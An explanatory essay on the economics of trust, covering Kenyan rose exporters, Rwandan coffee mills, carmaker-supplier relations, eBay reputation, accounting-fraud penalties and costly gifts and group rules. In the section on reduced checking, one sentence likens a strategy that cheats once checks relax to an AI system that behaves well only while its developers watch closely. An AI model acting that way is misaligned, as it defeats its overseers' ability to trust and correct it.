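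One of the paper's tests examines how orders respond to the auction price. If the value of future business limits what the two parties can entrust to each other, they must trade fewer roses whenever the price rises. In the example, a relationship worth €40,000 can support only 160,000 roses at an auction price of 25 cents, because 160,000 × €0.25 is again €40,000. In theory, a 1 per cent rise in price should therefore reduce the quantity by 1 per cent. In the data the reduction was 0.94 per cent. The margin of error is wide (anything from about 0.2 to 1.7 would fit), but the result suggests that growers and buyers traded less than they would have liked because neither could trust the other with more.

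A higher price would not have solved the problem. In the example, raising the contract price from 12 to 16 cents reduces the grower's temptation by €8,000, but it increases the buyer's temptation not to pay by the same amount, because the buyer now owes that much more.

### Why older relationships are worth more

A relationship's estimated value rose by about half when its number of past shipments doubled. Both sides gained, the grower rather more than the buyer. Part of the difference in value between old and new relationships comes from selection, since less valuable ones tend to end early. To allow for this, Macchiavello and Morjaria followed relationships that lasted through all three seasons before the violence, and still found the increase.

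The repeated-game condition does not explain it, because if both parties know each other's interests from the start, the best agreement they can sustain is the same in the first year as in the fifth. Macchiavello and Morjaria favour the explanation that buyers gradually learn whether a grower is reliable. In their model, an unreliable grower is one whose cooling, transport or management sometimes fails, rather than one that cheats. Neither the buyer nor the grower knows at first whether the grower has this problem.

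Suppose that a buyer starts out thinking a grower is 50 per cent likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable grower fails to deliver one shipment in twenty. After 10 good shipments the buyer should put the chance that the grower is reliable at 63 per cent, after 50 at 93 per cent, and after 100 at more than 99 per cent. By then the buyer has almost nothing left to learn from another delivery.

Learning could explain the growth in value, but so could partners getting better at working together, or investing in equipment and routines that are useful only to each other. The violence helped to distinguish between these explanations.

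### The violence of January 2008

The disputed result of Kenya's presidential election at the end of December 2007 set off ethnic violence in parts of the country, a few weeks before Valentine's Day. Of the 74 growers in the survey, 42 were in the affected regions. Growers there reported that, on average, half their workers were missing, compared with 1 per cent elsewhere, and that they could replace only about 5 per cent of them. None of the 74 had expected the violence or changed its plans beforehand.

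The growers in those regions had too few roses to supply everyone. They cut their auction sales by about half but their direct sales by only about 16 per cent, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. Direct buyers did not raise their prices to compete. The growers gave up money that week to keep their regular customers supplied.

Many also paid higher overtime wages to the workers who remained. A grower could hire extra guards, share transport with other farms, or set up camps where threatened workers could stay. The paper does not total this spending, but its effects show in how many workers growers kept. After adjusting for firms' staff, housing and location, growers that sold only at auction lost about 40 percentage points more of their workers than growers that sold only to direct buyers. That estimate comes from only 42 firms, and with fewer adjustments the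 gap was 17 points and not statistically significant. Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, in *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, also found smaller losses of workers and output among exporters with direct buyers.

Growers sent new direct buyers a smaller share of their usual roses than buyers with a few hundred past shipments. The share fell again beyond about 500 shipments, which takes a little over three years to reach at three shipments a week. About a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions were past that point. Outside those regions, the age of a relationship made no difference. The estimates are not very precise, and the initial rise is only borderline statistically significant.

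If growers were protecting their reputations, they should have spent the most on keeping up deliveries to buyers they had supplied for a moderate length of time. A new relationship is worth little, so the grower loses little if it ends. In a relationship of middling age, the grower has a lot to lose, and the buyer is still unsure enough to take a missed delivery as a bad sign. A buyer who has already received 800 good shipments will blame a missed delivery on the violence.

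Other explanations fit less well. If the parties had mainly been insuring each other against bad luck, buyers in the more valuable relationships should have accepted larger shortfalls from the grower, but deliveries generally held up better in those relationships. Buyers should also have raised the price to reward growers who delivered. They did not, and the reputation model explains why. A buyer who was already receiving as many roses as it could be trusted to pay for could not credibly promise to pay more.

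The aftermath also fits this explanation. In the affected regions, 16 of 94 relationships did not survive to the next season, compared with 8 of 95 elsewhere. Growers who had delivered more during the violence were more likely to keep the customer and did better business with that customer the following season, although delivering more mattered less in the oldest relationships. By then, sales across the industry had returned to their previous level. Morjaria told the American Economic Association that buyers do not want to search for untested growers either.

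In the Kenyan model, the grower knows no more about its own reliability than the buyer does. It has no private information to reveal, so these deliveries were not quite costly signals. The grower spends money on them because the buyer sees only whether the roses arrive, not how much the grower spent to deliver them.

### Coffee mills in Rwanda

A relationship that depends on future business is weaker if one party can easily go elsewhere. In *Competition and Relational Contracts in the Rwanda Coffee Chain* (2020), the same two economists studied what happened to mills and farmers as more mills opened nearby.

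Rwandan farmers can sell freshly picked coffee cherries to a mill for about 200 francs a kilogram. If they clean and dry the cherries at home, they get only about 140 francs for the same weight. Many still do it, because dried coffee keeps and they can sell it months later when they need cash. A mill could offer them a better way to save by paying part of the price after the harvest, if farmers trusted it to pay. In a 2019 survey, a third of the farmers who reported such second payments said a mill had defaulted on one. Mills, in turn, lend farmers money and supply fertiliser and other inputs before the harvest, and they worry that a farmer will take the loan and then sell the cherries to somebody else.

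In 2012 the researchers surveyed almost every working mill in the country and five farmers for each. They scored each mill on three kinds of informal dealing: loans and inputs before the harvest, delayed payment for cherries, and help with later expenses. Mills with more rivals nearby scored lower. That alone is weak evidence that competition reduces informal dealing, since a new mill might open where farmers are already unhappy with the old one.

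To get around this, Macchiavello and Morjaria used a list of what makes a good mill site, drawn up in the early 2000s by engineers and agronomists who lacked the map data to apply it. The researchers assembled the data and scored every square kilometre of Rwanda. They then compared mills whose immediate surroundings were equally suitable but which differed in how suitable the land was 5 to 10 kilometres away. Good sites in that outer ring attract rivals for reasons that should have nothing to do with how the existing mill treats its farmers.

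One extra mill within 10 kilometres lowered the score for informal dealing by 0.28 standard deviations. The existing mill processed less coffee at a higher cost per kilogram, and the quality fell. Although farmers had another buyer, they sold fewer cherries to mills in total and dried more at home, and their revenue fell by about 8 per cent.

Competition did this damage in two ways. It gave farmers somewhere else to sell, which increased the temptation to break a promise. It also reduced the mill's profits, which left both sides with less future business to protect. The evidence for the second effect is that informal dealing declined even when the extra competition came from mills too far away for a particular farmer to use.

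The average mill in the study already had six competitors, so the results do not show that farmers would be better off with a single mill. VoxDev's *The dangers of emerging-market competition* argues that the warning should apply to other markets where people rely on informal agreements, but it may not apply everywhere. *Relational Contracts and Trust in a High-Tech Industry*, by Calzolari, Felli and colleagues, found that German carmakers and suppliers with more trust between them also had more competition among suppliers, though only for technically simple parts. A carmaker can choose how many suppliers to invite to bid and can stop inviting more if the competition starts to harm a relationship, whereas a Rwandan mill has no control over whether a rival opens nearby.

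### Carmakers and their suppliers

A supplier that builds a tool to make one model's door handles cannot do much else with it, so the carmaker can demand a lower price once the tool exists. Suppliers who expect this build fewer such tools. In Lyons's 1994 study of British engineering firms, 60 per cent said they were not using the best level of specialised investment with their main customer. This loss never appears in anyone's accounts, because the equipment that would have made the parts more cheaply was never built.

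In *The Economic Value of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relations*, Jeffrey Dyer and Wujin Chu (1997) tried to measure the costs of doing business that trust might affect. They list four: finding a partner, negotiating a contract, monitoring it, and arguing or imposing penalties when something goes wrong. Firms that expect fair treatment can leave more out of the contract, check less, and haggle less when circumstances change.

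Their published study, *The Role of Trustworthiness in Reducing Transaction Costs and Improving Performance*, appeared in 2003 and covers 344 relationships between suppliers and carmakers in the United States, Japan and Korea. Suppliers that saw the carmaker as more trustworthy had lower transaction costs and shared more information with it. The carmaker that suppliers trusted least spent much more of its face-to-face time with them on contracts and haggling than the most trusted did, and its procurement costs were five times as high. (These are the costs of arranging purchases, not the price of the parts.)

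This large difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares only the two extremes among the eight carmakers in the 1997 draft, and two car companies can differ in many ways besides trust. It is also unclear whether trust reduces haggling or haggling reduces trust, since a supplier will probably trust its customer less after a month of haggling. Dyer and Chu acknowledged the same difficulty with information sharing, which they expected to be both a cause and a result of trust.

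The Kenyan evidence is stronger than the car-parts evidence because exporters' relationships with their buyers did not cause the violence that followed the disputed election. In the car industry, a bad relationship with a carmaker can easily cause both distrust and haggling. The Kenyan violence also struck some growing regions and not others, without warning, and the researchers could compare how a single exporter treated different customers in the same week. Relationship age was not randomly assigned, however, so old and new customers may still have differed in ways not recorded.

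The surveys are more useful for showing which habits go with trust. *The Determinants and Economic Outcomes of Trust in Supplier-Buyer Relations*, by Chu and Dyer, reports that suppliers trusted carmakers that had regular ways of helping them improve and kept giving them business. *The Determinants of Trust in Supplier-Automaker Relationships* (Dyer and Chu, 2000) found that share ownership between carmaker and supplier was unimportant in all three countries. National culture cannot fully explain trust either, because American suppliers that sold to both Japanese and American carmakers tended to trust the Japanese ones more, according to *The Determinants of Inter-Firm trust in Supplier-Automaker Relationships* (1997). *Japanese Supplier Relations* describes how American carmakers traditionally bought parts at arm's length on short contracts and gave suppliers little part in the design.

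Help like Toyota's to its suppliers can be understood as an investment. When a carmaker sends engineers to improve a supplier's factory, it pays for their time at once and gets the money back through cheaper or better parts over the following years. If it drops the supplier soon afterwards, it loses most of what it spent. The help is therefore a reducible cost, one the giver can recover by keeping its word, and it gives the supplier reason to expect more orders. The supplier also has more to lose by cheating, since a customer that makes its factory more productive is hard to replace.

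But the supplier has to take a risk before it can receive any help. Engineers who can see where a factory wastes money can also tell how far its prices could fall. Toyota's international purchasing chief complained to Dyer in 1992 that many American suppliers would not let Toyota visit their plants or give it the information it needed, so it could not help them. Their caution was reasonable if earlier customers had used such information to push their prices down.

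General Motors was one of the three American carmakers in the 1997 sample. A 2014 paper by Helper and Henderson examines the company's difficulties. Macchiavello and Morjaria cite that paper for the idea that good management practices may depend on relational contracts inside a firm and with its partners. On that view, a carmaker could copy a rival's supplier programme exactly and get little from it if its suppliers did not believe the help would continue.

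### When fewer checks pay and when they invite cheating

Much of what a trusted carmaker saves is the cost of checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust in these terms, so that a party trusts its partner to the extent that it stops checking what the partner does. Under this definition, an outsider can observe trust and distinguish it from cooperation, since two firms that inspect every delivery may cooperate perfectly without trusting each other at all.

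Perret and colleagues' model starts from tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies whatever the partner did last time. This requires checking the partner's behaviour in every round, and most models ignore the effort that takes. Perret and colleagues reduce a player's payoff for each check and add a player called the truster. The truster checks every round until the partner has passed, say, three times, and after that checks at random, only a quarter of the time. If a check ever finds the partner cheating, the truster returns to tit-for-tat for good. In a relationship of 50 rounds with an honest partner, the truster makes about 15 checks instead of 50.

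The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit this player. It cooperates for three rounds, until the truster relaxes, and then cheats from then on. Perret and colleagues compare this strategy to an AI system that behaves well only while its developers are watching closely.

How many checks are enough depends on what the cheat can take before one catches it. Using the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, let honesty pay 10 a round and cheating 60, and suppose that 50 rounds remain. An honest partner can expect 500. If the truster checks one round in five, a cheat gets away with it for five rounds on average and collects 300, so honesty pays better. If the truster checks one round in ten, the cheat collects 600. The dividing line is a check in 12 per cent of rounds. With only ten rounds left, honesty is worth 100 and the truster would have to check 60 per cent of the time. (The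 sums ignore discounting, which would make more checks necessary.)

Checking less often can still be a mistake, because the partner may not care about the next 50 rounds. Suppose each check costs 2. Checking one round in five instead of every round saves 80 over 50 rounds if the partner is honest. If the partner starts cheating at once, the victim loses 50 a round for about five rounds instead of one, an extra loss of 200. By the threshold formula, a firm should check less often only if it is at least 71 per cent sure (200/280) that its partner is honest. The three trial rounds add little to that confidence if a clever cheat would pass them too.

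Perret and colleagues let these strategies compete in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. When checking took a lot off a player's payoff and the temptation to cheat was strong, adding the relaxed strategy increased cooperation, even though the cheating strategy designed to exploit it was present. It made little difference in the stag hunt, where players who cooperate unconditionally do well without checking.

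Trusters also did better when players sometimes made mistakes. A tit-for-tat player that sees one accidental failure retaliates, its partner retaliates back, and cooperation collapses. A truster often doesn't notice the failure and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the relaxed strategy added most to cooperation when players made mistakes in about 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. The rose buyers who blamed a missed delivery on the violence were avoiding the same kind of collapse, but they knew about the failure and chose to excuse it.

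The researchers then cut the truster's checks from 25 per cent of rounds to 4 per cent. When players could make mistakes, this increased cooperation in the stag hunt but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma, where fewer checks gave cheats more time. The model's rules are fixed, so nobody can win back lost trust or decide to check more often when the stakes rise. A little evidence suggests that people behave similarly. In an experiment that Perret and colleagues cite, players in a repeated trust game checked what their partner had done less often when checking cost money, and less often in later rounds.

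A real buyer can also choose when to check. In many of the Kenyan relationships, the temptation is greatest in a predictable week, the one before Valentine's Day, so a buyer who inspects one shipment in ten for most of the year would do well to inspect every shipment that week.

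## Online sellers and accused firms: what a good name earns and what losing it costs

Kenyan rose growers earned trust from one buyer at a time, but a seller on the internet will probably never deal with the same buyer again and so has little future business with that buyer to protect. The seller still has a reputation to lose if each buyer tells the next one what happened. According to *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2002), such reputations can deter cheating and keep bad sellers from entering the market.

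### Postcards under two names

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale with a 1, a 0 or a −1. In the early 2000s each listing showed the seller's net score, the number of users who had praised them minus the number who had complained. Several studies found that sellers with high scores got better prices, but those sellers also had more experience and may have written better descriptions or stocked better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by having one dealer sell under several names.

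The dealer, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000, with a single complaint. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of lots, matched by subject and value. He used a random device to choose which lot of each pair to list under his usual name. He listed the other under a new name two weeks earlier or later, at the same starting price and with the same information. The new accounts had their own layouts and email addresses so that buyers would not notice the connection.

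Resnick and colleagues dropped two pairs because of a pricing error. In the other 198, Swanson sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under the usual name and 56 per cent of those listed under the new names. After allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more when the seller used the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 1 per cent less to 18 per cent more.

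The public score may not explain all of the difference. People who had bought from Swanson and left him feedback made up 24 per cent of the bidders on lots listed under his usual name and 11 per cent on lots listed under the new names, counting each person once per lot. Some of them may have paid more because they remembered him.

Resnick and colleagues then tested the effect of complaints. They bought lots from three of their own new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each account, saying the goods were not as described. In 35 more matched pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 40 per cent of their lots and those without sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prices did not differ measurably either.

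Buyers had good reason to care about complaints. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with one neutral or negative rating went on to disappoint 2.5 per cent of their next customers, compared with 0.7 per cent for those with none. But buyers probably looked only at the net score and did not click through to the comments. Another study found that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003.

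### Why honest sellers have to earn a premium

Adam Smith noticed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than other workmen of equal skill, because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981) explain why in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. A seller who cares only about money has no reason to protect future business that just covers his costs, so good quality has to sell at a premium.

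The size of the necessary premium comes from Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published in revised form in 1983. Suppose that a good item costs 100 to make and a poor one costs 60, and that buyers find out which they have only after paying. Let interest be 10 per cent a round, which is the same as a discount factor of about 0.91. If good items sell for 104, an honest seller makes 4 now and 4 in every later round. The later rounds are worth 4/0.10 = 40 today, so honesty is worth 44. A cheat who sells a poor item for 104 also makes 44, and then nobody will pay him for good quality again. At any price below 104, cheating is more profitable. In general, the smallest premium that keeps a seller honest is

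premium = r × (cost of good quality − cost of poor quality)

where r is the interest rate per round.

A newcomer cannot charge 104, because buyers have no reason to believe him. They will pay him only 60, as they would for a poor item. If he is honest, he loses 40 on his first sale and then makes 4 a round. Those later profits are worth 40 on the day of the first sale, so over the life of the business the premium only repays the early loss with interest.

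If newcomers could charge 104 at once, a cheat could sell one poor item, close the account and open another. Klein and Leffler assumed that a cheat could not return to the same trade under a new name. Cheats can do so on eBay, so buyers have to be wary of all newcomers, including honest ones. The 8.1 per cent difference in the postcard experiment is therefore as much a penalty for being new as a reward for being established.

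A newcomer can also buy trust by spending on the brand. Suppose that good items sell for 106, which makes honesty worth 66 and a single act of cheating worth 46. A newcomer who has visibly spent 60 on signs and advertising can recover it only by staying honest, so buyers can believe him from his first sale. The advertisements don't need to contain any information, as long as people can see that they were expensive. Klein and Leffler suggest that this may be why shops selling high-quality goods install luxurious fitted carpet, which would be worth little anywhere else.

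The premium has to be larger when buyers are slow to notice poor quality. If they take five rounds, a cheat saves 40 in each, and the premium must rise from 4 to about 24. The premium can be smaller when the law forbids the worst goods. If the cheapest legal item costs 80 to make instead of 60, a cheat saves only 20 and a premium of 2 is enough. A minimum standard therefore helps buyers of good items, even though those items already exceed it, but it hurts people who wanted the cheapest items.

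Resnick and colleagues could not say whether the 8.1 per cent premium was enough to keep eBay sellers honest, because they did not know how much a seller could gain by cheating. A dealer who kept a week's payments and sent nothing would gain, at most, roughly what the premium brings in over 13 weeks of steady sales. That would not tempt a dealer who expected to trade for years, provided buyers raised the alarm within a week or two. If buyers took two months, the gain could be more than two years' worth of premiums.

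### Buying and selling a name

An owner who is about to retire has no future premiums to protect. In the example, she would make 44 by cheating in her last round and 4 by staying honest. But if she can sell the business's name next round for 44, which is worth 40 today, she also makes 44 by staying honest. The economist David Kreps argued in 1990 that a firm's name can keep a succession of short-term owners honest in this way, since each can sell the name only if its reputation is still good. Building such a name from nothing would also cost 44, because a newcomer loses 40 a round earlier and forgoes 4 in interest.

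The new owner may protect the name's reputation or exploit it, depending partly on how patient she is. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, keeping the name is worth 4 + 80 = 84 to her, more than the 44 she could get by cheating, so she will not cheat. At 25 per cent, keeping it is worth only 4 + 16 = 20, so she will sell poor goods until customers notice. Either buyer would pay 40 for the name, and the retiring owner would get the same money from both.

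Customers would care who had bought a firm's name, but they may not know it was sold. Steven Tadelis showed in 1999 that when customers cannot see names being sold, good names cannot end up only with good owners. An incompetent newcomer may be willing to pay more for a good name than a capable one, because it has to buy the name that a capable newcomer could build by doing good work.

### What firms lose when their accounts prove false

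A large company's good name has no price of its own, but the company's share price falls when that name is damaged. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 companies that American federal authorities pursued for false accounts between 1978 and 2002, and followed the cases until November 2005.

For each case they identified the days when news came out, from the first sign of trouble to the final settlement. They compared the change in the company's share price with the rest of the market on each of those days and added up the differences. The first bad news, often the company's own admission of irregularities, cost shareholders an average of 25 per cent in one day. Over all the news days, the 384 companies with full data lost an average of 38 per cent of their value.

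Part of that fall only corrects a share price that false accounts had inflated. Suppose a company's assets are worth 100 in honest accounts, and investors in its industry pay 1.5 times the reported value of assets. Its shares are worth 150. If managers falsely report assets of 110, the shares rise to 165, and when the truth comes out they should fall by 15 even if nobody thinks worse of the company. To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each company's largest asset write-off in any year of the case by the usual ratio of share value to assets in its industry. They then subtracted the correction and the legal penalties from the total loss, and counted the rest as lost reputation.

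| Part of the loss, 384 companies | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and shareholder lawsuits | 13.6 | 8.8% |
| Correction of the inflated share price | 37.4 | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation (the remainder) | 101.5 | 66.6% |

For every dollar that a company added to its value with false accounts, it lost that dollar plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. The reputation figure reflects the worse terms that lenders, customers and suppliers were likely to offer afterward. It also includes the cost of managers' time and new controls required by an investigation, which isn't quite the same as lost trust.

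The weakest part of the method is the correction, since any error in it becomes an error in the estimate of lost reputation. Karpoff and colleagues calculated the correction in two ways for 47 of the later cases. Reputation made up 47 per cent of the loss when they used write-offs and 72 per cent when they used restated profits.

Both calculations assume that investors had valued the company at its industry's usual multiple, which may be wrong for the companies most likely to falsify their accounts. Suppose a company earns 10 and would be worth 150 at the usual 15 times earnings. Its managers report 11, and investors who think it is growing fast pay 25 times that, or 275. When the truth comes out, the company's market value falls by 125, all of which corrects the inflated price. The profit-based method would count only 15 as correction and the other 110 as lost reputation. Karpoff and colleagues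 tested an industry ratio 50 per cent higher and found that lost reputation was still more than five times the legal penalties, but in this example that adjustment would count only another 7.5 as correction.

They argue that their estimate is more likely too low than too high. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange during their cases, and the estimate leaves out any losses after that. Many of the write-offs had nothing to do with the false accounts, which makes the correction too large. Among the companies that survived, reputation accounted for 73 per cent of the loss. It seems safe to conclude that lost reputation usually cost more than the courts and regulators did, but the ratio of more than seven to one is much less certain.

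Even a loss this large may not deter managers from falsifying accounts, because shareholders bear the loss and some managers will not be caught. There were about 40 per cent as many enforcement actions as companies that restated their accounts over the same years. If we use 40 per cent as a very rough guess at the chance of being caught, the expected extra loss falls from $3.08 to about $1.23 for each dollar of inflation.

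A company's reputation also suffers less when the company harms people it does not trade with. Karpoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which firms that broke environmental rules suffered no important loss of reputation. A polluting factory's neighbours are often not its customers, so they cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. False accounts, by contrast, mislead the investors and lenders whose money the company needs.

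### Names that mislead

Resnick and colleagues created complaints by buying from themselves through fictitious accounts, and a dishonest seller could create praise in the same way, or pay others to write it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, convincing praise costs 10. A cheat can buy it, sell one poor item at 104 for a profit of 34, then start again under another name. Praise is a reliable guide only if faking it costs more than the 44 that a cheat can make from it. Once buyers realise that faking it costs less, they will stop paying extra to sellers who have it, and honest sellers will lose the return on their early losses.

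Genuine ratings can also be too positive to be very useful. About half of eBay's buyers left feedback, and only 1 per cent of the ratings that sellers received were negative. The most successful new account in the postcard experiment finished the first stage with 17 positive ratings and no complaints. Suppose that a good seller gets a complaint from one customer in a hundred and a careless one from one in twenty. A good seller would then have such a record 84 per cent of the time, and a careless one 42 per cent. A buyer who first thought the two equally likely should therefore be only 67 per cent sure that the seller is good. If disappointed customers tend not to leave feedback, the record is even weaker evidence.

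A seller can also earn a good name honestly and then use it for one large fraud. Klein and Leffler's premium keeps sellers honest only if a cheat cannot sell too much before customers find out. In the example, the premium must rise from 4 to about 9 if a cheat can sell two poor items at once, and to 400 if he can sell ten. If he can sell eleven or more, no premium is large enough, because raising the price increases his gain from cheating at least as much as his gain from staying honest.

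A seller's score can also mislead buyers if he switches to more expensive goods. eBay's score counted each satisfied buyer once, however little that buyer had spent, so a seller could build a good score on $5 postcards and then use it to advertise a $1,600 guitar that did not exist. Buyers could pay through an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive, but few did.

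## Gifts, sacrifices and hostages: spending that proves commitment

A seller who has ruined one eBay account can open another, and a cheat who moves to a new town can find business partners who have never heard of him. The threat of losing a partner does little to deter someone who can always find another to cheat. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, suggested that the old custom of gift-giving helps solve this problem. If people must give gifts at the start of every relationship, a cheat has to keep buying them, which can discourage cheating even if nobody has any use for the gifts.

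### Why the gift has to be wasted

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, honesty yielded 10 a round and cheating an honest partner yielded 60. For a patient party with a discount factor of 0.9, lasting honesty was worth 100, more than the 60 from a single betrayal. But if a cheat can find a new honest partner every round, it collects 60 each time, a stream worth 600, so even a patient party will cheat.

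Now suppose that new partners must exchange gifts that cost 56 each and are worth nothing to the recipient. An honest party buys one gift and keeps its partner, which leaves it with 100 − 56 = 44. A cheat needs a new gift for every victim, so it makes only 4 a round, worth 40 in total, which is slightly less than the honest party makes.

Corbett (2008), in *Gift Giving Between Computational Agents in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, sets out the general condition from Carmichael and Macleod's model. Let A be what each partner earns per round when both cooperate, B what a cheat earns from an honest partner, D what each earns when neither cooperates, and δ the discount factor. The cost of the gift, g, must satisfy

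(B − A)/δ < g < (A − D)/(1 − δ)

If the gift costs less than the lower limit, cheating and moving on is still profitable. If it costs more than the upper limit, it uses up everything an honest party could gain from the relationship. With the numbers above, the limits are about 56 and 100.

For the impatient party with a discount factor of 0.8, the lower limit on the gift is 62.5 and the upper limit is 50, so no gift will work. The two limits are equal at a discount factor of five-sixths, the same point at which honesty became worthwhile for partners who had nobody else to cheat. A gift can therefore keep people honest even when new victims are easy to find, but only if they are patient enough.

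In this simple version of the model, honest people and cheats give the same gift, so the recipient learns nothing about the giver. The custom works by making repeated cheating unprofitable. Corbett simulated this with 100 computer agents. Honest agents cooperated with any partner who gave a large enough gift, while cheats gave the gift, cheated and left. Most agents in each new generation copied their parents or whichever strategy had earned more. Nobody cooperated without gifts, and cooperation became possible with them. But cooperation was bound to fail without gifts because Corbett had programmed the honest agents to cheat anyone who didn't give one, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not really test it.

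Cash would not work as a gift, because two partners who hand each other 56 are back where they started. A gift deters cheats through the difference between what it costs the giver and what it is worth to the receiver. If the partners exchange watches that resell for three-quarters of their price, each watch has to cost 224 to waste 56. But a cheat could pass each victim's watch on to the next victim, so it would buy only one gift and earn 600 − 56 = 544. Corbett calls such agents recyclers and notes that they can take over a population. Flowers are harder to recycle because they wilt before the receiver can give them to someone else.

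*Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols* (Camerer, 1988) finds that inefficient gifts can be better signals of a person's intention to invest in a relationship. One possible explanation is that a gift useless to the receiver doesn't attract people who only want gifts. A one-way cash payment would also cost the giver something, but it would give the receiver a reason to collect payments from newcomers and then drop them.

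Presents can also show how well the giver knows the receiver's tastes, which is why people buy them in a model by Prendergast and Stole (2001). The giver could instead hand over cash and describe what she would have bought, but buying the present may be more convincing because a wrong guess wastes money, and someone who doesn't know the receiver well is more likely to guess wrong.

People do seem to give gifts when they are unsure of a relationship. Caplow (1984) studied Christmas presents in an American town he called Middletown, and argued that ritual gifts go to people whose goodwill the giver needs but cannot take for granted. This supports Carmichael and Macleod's theory only loosely, because people give Christmas presents every year, while the partners in the theory stop giving once they have settled down together.

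### Groups that make membership costly

A commune may attract newcomers who enjoy the shared meals but leave the ploughing to others. It often cannot tell who is working hard, and it may not want to expel people. Iannaccone (1992) argued in *Sacrifice and Stigma* that strange and apparently wasteful rules can help such a group even if its members are rational. A ban on alcohol or a rule about odd clothing deters people with only a mild interest in joining. It also makes life outside the group less enjoyable for those who do join, so they put more time and money into the group.

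Real communes alone cannot show whether this theory is right, because some people may simply like sacrifice. *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) therefore tested it in a laboratory, without religion or a shared identity. Players in groups of four each received ten tokens. In the ordinary version, a token was worth 1.00 to a player who kept it. If the player contributed it to the group, all four members received 0.40, or 1.60 in total. Each player earned the most by contributing nothing, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

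In the new version, players first chose how much of their private earnings they were willing to give up by picking a value between 0.55 and 0.95 for each token they kept. Nobody received the lost money. The experimenters then grouped players who had made similar choices and set the value of a kept token in each group to the average of its members' choices. Keeping every token still earned a player the most, since even 0.55 is more than the 0.40 the player got back from contributing one. But when a kept token was worth 0.55, contributing it cost the player only 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the ordinary game.

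About 43 per cent of the 120 players gave up more than the minimum in the first round that offered the choice. Groups that gave up more than the minimum also contributed more.

| Average tokens contributed, out of 10 | Groups that gave up more than the minimum | Groups that gave up the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First round, players who had already tried the ordinary game | 3.75 | 1.34 |
| First round, players new to the game | 4.89 | 2.50 |
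| Second round, all players | 4.75 | 1.40 |

The sacrifice kept out many free riders, as intended. Aimone and colleagues identified free riders by asking players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Only 16 or 17 per cent of the free riders chose a group with a larger sacrifice, compared with between 42 and 59 per cent of the other types. Contributions rose partly because many free riders stayed out and partly because contributing had become cheaper.

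Members of the groups with larger sacrifices earned slightly more on average, despite the money they had thrown away, but they also ran a greater risk of ending up worse off for it. If members contribute 1.4 tokens each at a private value of 0.95, they earn about 10.4 each. At a private value of 0.55, they must contribute about 4.7 tokens each to earn the same. If one or two free riders join, the others may have sacrificed for nothing.

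### Eighty-three American communes

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected data on the rules and rituals that 83 nineteenth-century American communes imposed on their members. Some communes banned alcohol, tobacco or meat, and some required celibacy or the surrender of all possessions. If such sacrifices encourage people to work for the group, communes that demanded more of them should have lasted longer.

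Religious communes with more costly requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of requirements made no detectable difference. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many costly requirements as the secular ones and generally lasted longer. Jonathan Haidt, in *The Righteous Mind* (2012), quotes figures from an earlier study by Sosis of 200 communes. Twenty years after their founding, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones.

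Survival could lead to more rules, rather than the reverse. Suppose that every commune adopts a new prohibition every five years and that the prohibitions do nothing. A commune that lasts 50 years will end with ten, and one that collapses after five will have one. The same pattern would appear if only united communes could impose harsh rules, because a quarrelsome commune that tried to ban marriage would soon lose its members. Communes that lasted also had more time to write down their rules for historians to find.

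In Iannaccone's theory, strict rules attract committed people and keep others out, so a difference in who joins supports the theory. But such selection would not help a group that already has its members. If a struggling commune's members are half-hearted, a sudden ban on coffee may annoy them without making them more devoted.

An experiment with members of Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements) leaves the same question open. *Does It Pay To Pray?* reports that religious men cooperated more than religious women. Men perform most of the collective ritual in Orthodox Judaism, and the women in these communities share their beliefs and way of life, so the difference is some evidence that ritual itself matters. But the experimenters had proposed two explanations for the link: ritual makes people more cooperative, or more cooperative people take part in more ritual. The second remains possible,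 because men who already felt more loyal to the kibbutz may also have prayed together more often.

Later evidence gives less support to the idea that religion keeps communes alive. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, followed 454 modern American communes from 1995, controlling for several other influences. Religion had no significant direct effect on survival, though a commune's population, age and whether it owned its land did matter. Religion could still have helped indirectly, for example by attracting more members, and modern religious communes may be less strict than those of the nineteenth century.

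It is also unclear whether sacrifices build trust in secular groups. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* compared 11 such groups, including four American college fraternities. The fraternities demanded more of their members than the social clubs did, but trust among members was about the same in both. This seems to conflict with the laboratory result. The results may differ because the laboratory sacrifice reduced what players could earn by keeping their tokens, while a week of humiliating initiation barely changes a student's other options. The laboratory players also chose a group only for its level of sacrifice, whereas students may join a fraternity for other reasons, such as its parties.

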